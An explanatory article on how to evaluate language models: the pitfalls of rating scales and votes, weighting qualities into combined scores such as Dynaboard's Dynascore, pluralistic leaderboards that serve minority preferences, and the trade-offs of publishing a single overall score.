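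The weakness of ratings is that people use the scale differently. If a generous rater sees mostly model A and a strict one mostly model B, A will look better than it is. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by writing out what each point on the scale meant and testing the raters on 17 examples. Correlations between pairs of raters across single replies still ranged from 0.48 to 0.72, and raters disagreed most about conciseness and understandability. If every rater scores all the models, comparing the models within each rater's scores removes the effect of differences in generosity.

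Rating scales can also saturate. The LLM judges gave most replies full marks for understandability, so their scores could hardly distinguish the models. Votes work better in this case, since people can usually say which of two clear replies they prefer.

Votes work badly when a quality is more like a threshold. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) describes a pilot in which raters struggled to say which of two reasonable replies was more reasonable, because a reply either made sense in the conversation or didn't, so the researchers switched to a yes-or-no question. Safety is probably similar, which would help explain HUMAINE's 65 percent tie rate. An evaluator could ask whether each reply contains anything harmful, count the failures, and use votes for qualities such as tone and clarity.

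In *HELM Instruct*, two human ratings of a reply on all five criteria cost $0.76 plus fees, so rating 500 replies from one model would cost about $380 before fees. GPT-4's ratings, when averaged over a whole collection of instructions, correlated with those of the two human groups at 0.85 and 0.90, but on single replies the correlations were only 0.66 and 0.56. A judge like GPT-4 could therefore have been used to estimate the averages, but not to make a decision about any particular reply.

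### Weighting the qualities

Once the scores are separate, someone still has to choose a model. Suppose a study gives three models these scores out of 100.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 65 | 90 | 60 |
| Model C | 75 | 75 | 75 |

The total is the sum of the scores, each multiplied by its weight. If accuracy counts for 60 percent and the other two qualities for 20 percent each, A's total is 0.6 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.2 × 60 = 78.

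| Weights (accuracy, clarity, speed) | Model A | Model B | Model C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 78 | 69 | 75 | A |
| 20%, 60%, 20% | 66 | 79 | 75 | B |
| Equal | 70 | 72 | 75 | C |

Calculating the weights at which the top-ranked model changes is more useful than arguing about exact weights. If clarity and speed share the remaining weight equally, A ranks first whenever accuracy gets more than half the total. A hospital would clearly give accuracy more than half and a greeting-card company would give it less, so neither needs to settle on an exact figure. Either could also set a minimum accuracy before weighing the scores. A minimum of 70 would rule out B, however clearly it writes.

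The scores in this example share a scale, but real measures often don't, and nobody can add gigabytes to percentage points. Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, convert everything into points of performance. They list the models in order of performance and, for each neighbouring pair, divide the difference in memory by the difference in performance. The average of these ratios is the exchange rate, and the total is

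Dynascore = sum of (weight × value / exchange rate)

Memory is measured as the amount saved, so that a higher number is always better. By default, performance gets half the weight, and speed, memory, fairness and robustness get an eighth each.

Applying the method to the published figures for judging sentiment gives an exchange rate of about 2.4 gigabytes of memory per point of performance. More than 60 percent of that comes from one pair of models, RoBERTa and T5, which differ by 0.54 points and 4.9 gigabytes. Without that pair, a gigabyte would count for more than twice as many points. Adding a new model also changes the rate, so an existing model's total can change even if the model itself hasn't. The rates are best treated as Ma and colleagues describe them, as a starting point for readers to adjust.

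Adding qualities to a combined score can also reward useless behaviour. On the sentiment task, a program that gave every text the same answer had a Dynascore of 57.9. FastText, a real classifier, had 57.4, although its performance score was much higher (53.3 compared with 35.9). The fairness test swaps names and pronouns in a text and checks whether the answer changes, so a program that ignores the text gets a perfect score. Requiring a minimum performance score would have excluded the program.

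Dynaboard lets readers change the weights and immediately see the new ranking. When its creators shifted weight to speed and memory, FastText rose from seventh place to third. The topic-weighting interface that Jung and colleagues published in April 2026 applies the same idea to Arena votes. In their study, ten people with experience of AI models used it to choose one for a particular job. One participant, who was thinking of school mathematics, left out the advanced topics. Another ignored a model's 100 percent win rate in a category because it was based on few votes. Several read the prompts in a category before trusting its name.

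The study didn't test whether people ended up with better models. Someone can also adjust the weights until their favourite model wins. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that readers may bring narrow aims or their organisation's biases. One participant described the sensible precaution of agreeing on priorities with the team before showing anyone the ranking.

### A list that includes a large minority's favourite

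A public site may still want to publish one list for everyone. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows how badly the usual list can serve a minority. Suppose 60 percent of users rank six models in the order a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40 percent rank them in the reverse order. In every pair, the model with the earlier letter wins 60 percent of the votes, so Bradley-Terry ranks the models from a to f. Someone who tries only the top three will see a, b and c, the three models that 40 percent of users like least.

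They also construct a second population, with ten equal groups and more mixed tastes, that produces exactly the same result for every pair. In this population, everyone's favourite is a, b or c, so the same top three suits everybody. No calculation based on the pairwise totals can tell the two populations apart, so the site has to know which votes came from the same person.

As a remedy, Haghtalab and colleagues propose a test called local stability. A top-*k* list passes unless more than 1/*k* of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In the first population, the list of a, b and c fails because 40 percent of users prefer f to all three, which is above the limit of a third. If f replaces c, the list passes because it then includes every user's favourite.

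The method builds such a list in rounds. It finds a few models that suit many users, sets those users aside, and looks for models that suit the rest. For a list of *k* models, the proof guarantees that at most about 16/*k* of users will prefer the same outside model to everything on the list, which restricts nothing until the list has more than 16 models. For a full ranking, the best guarantee is about four times weaker.

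The simulations are more encouraging. Haghtalab and colleagues took 20 leading Arena models and created artificial users whose tastes clustered around the rankings for 20 kinds of prompt. The Bradley-Terry list failed the test for the top four and top five when tastes within each cluster were similar, and for the top five when they were somewhat more varied. Both new ranking methods passed for every list length. But each artificial user's preferences among the models never changed, whereas a real person may prefer one model for code and another for recipes.

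The method also requires choosing which pairs each person sees, and the number of comparisons per person grows with the length of the list. Arena voters average only a few votes each, so the method would suit a paid panel better than a public website. Readers would also need to be told that third place no longer means a model beats the fourth-place model on average.

### The case for a single number

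A single total score is simple, and people who won't read five tables can use it. It also lets them compare models tested by different teams, provided the teams used the same questions and weights. HUMAINE's results give some support to using one. People found it easy to pick an overall winner but hard to separate the models on trust, and the pilot suggested that much of what people reported about particular qualities reflected one general impression.

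A single number also makes it harder to advertise selectively. Suppose three equally good models take part in a study of five unrelated qualities, and chance decides the winner of each. Any one of them has a

1 − (2/3)⁵ = 87 percent

chance of coming first on at least one quality, and its developer can put that in a press release. HUMAINE's five questions and 22 groups allow 110 separate rankings, so a developer has a lot to choose from. Dynaboard prevents one form of this by running every model on all the tests itself, which leaves developers no chance to report only their best results.

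The same risk applies to an evaluator who picks the weights after seeing the scores. In the three-model example, each model can win under weights that sound reasonable. The evaluator can prevent this by announcing the weights and the groups before collecting any data, and can still report the separate scores next to the total. If a small change in the weights would change the winner, the evaluator should state how small.
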